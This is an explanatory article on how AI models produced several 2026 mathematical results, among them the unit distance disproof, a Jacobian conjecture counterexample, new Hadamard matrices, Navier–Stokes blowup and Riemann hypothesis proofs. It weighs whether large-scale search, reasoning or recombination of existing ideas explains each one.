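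In principle, a base model could also have written those answers, but that means little if their probability is very low. For example, a proof might have a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> per attempt, with each attempt taking 1,000 tokens. A system that writes a million tokens a second would then need about 32 years to make a trillion attempts, and would still have a 37% chance of never producing the proof.

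## Were the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 found by search?

In 2026, language models helped settle several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The models may have searched on a huge scale, using learned judgement to decide what to try. They may have reasoned their way to the answers with little search, or recombined people's existing ideas, published or unpublished. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same result. For some of the most famous results, the public has seen the answers but not how the models reached them.

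### Points at unit distance

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. Two grid points are √65 apart if their coordinates differ by 1 and 8 or by 4 and 7, because 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. A point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at that distance, counting both orders and all signs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes the distance 1. Choosing √1,105 instead of √65 gives 32 neighbours. Larger grids allow more, but the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

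In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> unit distances. According to OpenAI (2026), the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians including Sawin, explains and simplifies the proof. Grid points can be written as numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. These numbers belong to a number field, a system made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. A field's degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two for *a* + *bi*. The natural generalisation is to choose another field and take more and more points from it. Sawin points out that for every field,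 the number of unit distances then grows at the same rate as in Erdős's grid, so anyone who tried this would see no sign that the choice of field mattered. The model instead kept a few primes fixed and let the degree grow without limit. In suitable fields, these primes split into more and more factors as the degree rises, and combining the factors in different ways produces more unit distances than the grid does.

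OpenAI had run the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model was general-purpose, with no program around it to search through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues say that it generated the proof in one shot, and that people then improved the exposition using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Arul Shankar, one of the nine, found that although the model succeeded in one shot, its chain of thought moved quickly through a vast number of ideas from many areas of mathematics. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. Most of the chain of thought was a search for a counterexample, though most experts believed the conjecture. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields and had thought of increasing the degree, but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

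Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of finding a proof by the hints an expert would need. If specifying the hints takes *k* bits (yes-or-no answers), and the expert then needs time *t* to finish, the difficulty is something like 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*, because a searcher without hints can try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to let the degree of the field grow while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks the hints are fairly short in total, since many of the other ideas were already in the literature. The hint to look for a counterexample takes only one bit, but it was worth more because so few people doubted the conjecture.

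Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like the nine would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to bring them together to look for one.

According to Liu, Anthropic reported days after OpenAI's announcement that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. This second result makes a single lucky run a less likely explanation, but the idea could still have come from the literature, because both models had presumably learned from much the same papers.

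### A counterexample short enough to check by hand

A polynomial map in three dimensions turns three numbers into three others using polynomial formulas. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together land in different places, but points farther apart may still land in the same place. Similarly, neighbouring points on a spiral ramp lie over different spots on the ground, but points one full turn apart can lie over the same spot.

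The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed for any number of dimensions in 1939, says that a polynomial map cannot behave like the ramp if its determinant is a non-zero constant. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

*F*<sub>1</sub> = *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)

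*F*<sub>2</sub> = *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*<sub>3</sub> = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. The table below shows that the map sends three different points to (−¼, 0, 0). It lists the terms in the same order as the formulas. At the second and third points, *xy* = −3/2 and *u* = −½.

| Point (*x*, *y*, *z*) | *F*<sub>1</sub> | *F*<sub>2</sub> | *F*<sub>3</sub> |
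|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

A map that sends three different points to the same point has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They also extended it to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

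The map is easy to check but looks almost impossible to find by trial, for reasons Terence Tao gives in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The map has degree 7, and the determinant of a typical map of that degree is a polynomial of degree 18 in three variables. Every coefficient except the constant has to be zero. Tao counts 1,299 such equations, although the formula in the post gives 1,329, and compares them with the 120 coefficients of a polynomial of degree 7. The map consists of three such polynomials, so it has 360 coefficients, still far fewer than the number of equations. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10<sup>172</sup> maps to try, and they would not include this one, which has a coefficient of 12.

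The count applies to a search that uses no information about the answer's structure. Only 16 of this map's 360 coefficients are non-zero. The map also has a symmetry. Multiplying *x* by a number *k*, dividing *y* by *k* and dividing *z* by *k*² multiplies the three outputs by 1/*k*², 1/*k* and *k*. Maps of degree up to 7 with this symmetry have only 26 coefficients to choose, and the determinant gives only 36 equations. The 26 coefficients still allow too many combinations for blind guessing, but algebra software might be able to solve the equations directly. As with the graph that Wagner's program found, choosing the right smaller space would remove most of the difficulty.

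Tao starts his explanation of the example by multiplying a linear polynomial *L* = *as* + *bt* by a quadratic *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*², which gives a cubic.

1. A typical cubic splits into three different linear factors. Any of them can serve as *L*, with the other two multiplied together as *Q*, so three pairs give the same product.
2. If *L* and *Q* have no root in common, a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to *L*. Nearby pairs therefore give different products, apart from a change of scale such as doubling *L* and halving *Q*.
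3. Requiring *a*²*e* − *abd* + *cb*² = 1 fixes the scale and rules out common roots. The pair's five coefficients now have one condition, which leaves four dimensions, as many as the cubic has coefficients.
4. Requiring the cubic's *s*²*t* coefficient, *ad* + *bc*, to be 1 leaves three dimensions on each side.

The resulting map is three-to-one overall but never merges nearby points, so its Jacobian determinant is never zero. That determinant is a polynomial, and a polynomial that is never zero over the complex numbers must be constant, so the cancellations in Tao's count follow automatically.

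The remaining requirement is that polynomial formulas convert all the allowed pairs into three unrestricted numbers and back. When *a* is not zero, the two conditions determine *d* and *e* from *a*, *b* and *c*. When *a* is zero, they become *cb*² = 1 and *bc* = 1, which force *b* = *c* = 1 and leave *d* and *e* free. Tao shows that the two cases join smoothly, but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why. The three points in the table all correspond to the cubic *s*²*t* − *t*³/4 = *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2), each with a different factor as *L*.

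Mathematicians worked out this explanation after seeing the formula, so it does not show how Claude found it. Ramos and colleagues say that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. In the week of the announcement, Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reported that neither Alpöge's prompts nor the model's output was public. A model that had thought of factoring cubics could have reached the same formula with hardly any search, though the article treats the result as a feat of navigating an enormous search space.

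### The missing Hadamard matrices

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size, or order, that is a multiple of 4. From 2005, 668 was the smallest such order with no known matrix. On August 12, 2026, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced matrices for order 668 and the other 11 unsolved orders below 2,000.

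The matrices were published without the method used to find them. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, verified all twelve and looked for traces of the search in their structure. Each matrix is built from four sequences of signs, using a pattern from the 1960s. For order 668, each sequence has 166 signs, so the search has to choose 664 signs instead of all 446,224 entries. That still leaves about 10<sup>200</sup> possibilities. The sequences must also satisfy 83 conditions, one for each shift of the sequences against themselves. If the conditions behave as if independent, roughly one choice in 10<sup>100</sup> meets them all.

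At some orders, the search seems to have avoided most of this space by considering only sequences with special structure. The sequences for order 1,948 have a symmetry that reduces the number of free signs from 1,948 to 220. They also have unusually even frequency spectra, meaning that no repeating pattern in the signs is much stronger than any other. Egan and colleagues estimate that at most about one in 10<sup>17</sup> solutions with the same symmetry would have spectra this even, and infer that the search considered only sequences with such spectra. They found no sign of either restriction at order 668.

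In April, *Generating Hadamard matrices with transformers* (Williamson, Yacobi and Zinn-Justin, 2026) had combined local search with a transformer trained on that search's results. This method could produce about 5,000 matrices of order 148 an hour on one graphics processor, but the largest it found had order 252. Something in the August method was evidently much better. It may have been a search program that Claude wrote, as in AlphaEvolve, or a mathematical idea that made an ordinary search feasible. In either case, the matrices are new, though they follow an old pattern. Egan and colleagues have since constructed matrices for sixteen more orders that were open in the published literature.

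### Ten thousand agents on fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can blow up, reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Under the official problem statement, an example of blow-up may include a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI published such an example in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof.

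*Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) summarises OpenAI's report on the clearest case of search on a large scale. The effort involved about 10,000 agents working at once, 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion tokens of output. A single model writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to produce that many tokens. The agents reached the solution after about 88 hours and took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

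People chose the problems and decided where to move the agents. OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the remaining Millennium problems, in groups that tried different approaches. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 of them produced a promising result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. Codex collected useful findings from different groups, and OpenAI put these into later prompts.

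The problem without an outside force is better known, and many mathematicians expected it to be much harder. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge posted a proof that blowup also happens without the force. Liu describes the proof as heavily AI-assisted, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, and notes that they had not yet released its numerical part. Two mathematicians who already worked on such problems directed this research, so the result is weaker evidence of what a model can find without human direction.

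### From zeta zeros to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs that make it equal zero), apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly ½. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. AI models produced three major results on this subject between August and November.

The first came from a run in which Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Howlett reports in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that Claude soon gave up and turned to a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros have a real part of ½, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other agents to vet its approaches, while the staff did little more than encourage it to keep going. Anthropic presents the result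 as an extension of earlier mathematicians' ideas. The number theorist James Maynard told Howlett that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

In October, an internal OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis allows zeros with a real part above ½ but requires every real part to be at least a fixed distance below 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from it. The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that one would. Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which came from his and Radziwiłł's work.

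On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the full Riemann hypothesis and of the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions. He released it as 175,187 Lean files totalling about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled every file and ran the proof through two independently written checkers, which found no errors.

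Alpöge steered this search much more than Anthropic's staff had steered the one in August. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might fit together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof passed independent checks before anyone could read it in the ordinary way. Two days later, Rubinstein's guide to it had reached 265 pages and was still incomplete. Until mathematicians have a complete, readable account of the proof, they can be sure that the theorem is true but can't easily say which of the proof's ideas are new.

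### What 4,000 problems yielded

Daniel Litt, another of the nine who checked the unit distance proof, notes that mathematicians choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from working through lists of problems. Working through a list is also a search, but over problems instead of proofs. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on a list of 100, and the problems are independent, it has a 63% chance of solving at least one. Readers who hear only about that success will greatly overestimate the model. Wood similarly complained that the unit distance result did not show how often AI had claimed a proof and been wrong.

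OpenAI's release of October 6 is a rare case in which the number of attempted problems was reported. Liu reports that the company's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of results. If each family settles one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results, which also gives about 9%. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Even if all 17 belonged to different families and none of those results survived, the share solved would be 8.9%.

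The final figure could be lower, because about half of the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them. Liu and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 of them, and in every one they found mistakes that OpenAI's model had missed. Many mistakes can be repaired, so the 11 results may still be true. The manuscripts also differ in importance, and the one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis stood out.

AlphaProof Nexus had solved 2.5% of its Erdős problems earlier in the year, but its list was different. The percentage of problems solved also doesn't account for the number of attempts, so a rate of 9% could come from one attempt at each problem or from a thousand.

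### Search, reasoning or recombination?

Gowers's measure gives a rough idea of how much the outer search could have contributed. A program that tries *N* different hints can make up for about log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of missing guidance.

| Search | Number of tries | Bits of guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Failed ideas in the August zeta run | 650 | 9 |
| Agents on Navier–Stokes with a force | 10,000 | 13 |
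| Messages in the same effort | 2.7 million | 21 |
| Blind choice of signs for order 668 | about 10<sup>100</sup> | 332 |

Even if every message about Navier–Stokes had tested a different hint, trial and error would have settled only about 21 yes-or-no decisions. OpenAI's formal proof has about 230,000 lines and must involve far more decisions than that. On this estimate, nearly all the pruning came from the model's own judgement, and running 10,000 agents added only modestly to it.

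But the estimate assumes that the search has to get everything right in one attempt. If the same 2.7 million messages were spread evenly over 1,000 stages, each stage would get 2,700 tries, or about 11 bits. The total would be about 11,000 bits, provided the agents could recognise a useful result at the end of each stage. Clues bring the same gain to rerooted tree search. Sharing partial results between groups may therefore have mattered more than the number of agents.

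The unit distance disproof is the best evidence that a model can make a mathematical breakthrough without an outer search program. No such program kept a tree of attempts or passed findings between agents. Any searching took place within a single chain of thought, where the model could use what it learned from one failed attempt in the next. The Jacobian counterexample and the Hadamard matrix of order 668 could each have come from such reasoning or from an outer search.

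Recombination fits many of the results, especially the quasi-Riemann proof and the unit distance disproof. But it describes what the proofs contain, not how a model found them, so it isn't an alternative to search. There are about 170 billion ways to choose three theorems from a list of 10,000, and nearly all of them are useless. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website of Erdős problems, credits AI's successes to patience with paths that people would dismiss, combined with familiarity with a vast range of techniques, which amounts to a large search guided by a broad prior.

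A more serious objection would be that the decisive ideas came from people who had not published them. According to Liu, researchers in the field raised this possibility about their own unpublished work after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August, each with a Lean certificate.

The dispute over Navier–Stokes is better documented. Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They had used Codex in their research, and Buckmaster said that drafts had gone into it. He asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them, but did not accuse the company of using them. According to Awan, OpenAI later replied that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex over the previous two months could have affected its system, through training or otherwise. It also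 said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. Awan concludes that there is no basis for saying OpenAI copied the research.

The pair's work did influence the search in another way. OpenAI says it began testing the Millennium problems partly because it heard rumours on September 1 that two of them had been solved, and it later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Such a rumour contains no mathematics, but it makes a long search seem worthwhile. AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets had improved in a similar way once its prompt included the statement that a better answer existed.

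Wood notes that the model's unit distance paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. If a person had written the paper, readers would assume the author did not know that work, but a language model has in some sense read all of it. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the chain of thought probably shows the model using papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, who had constructed number fields of the kind the proof needed but had not applied them to points in the plane.
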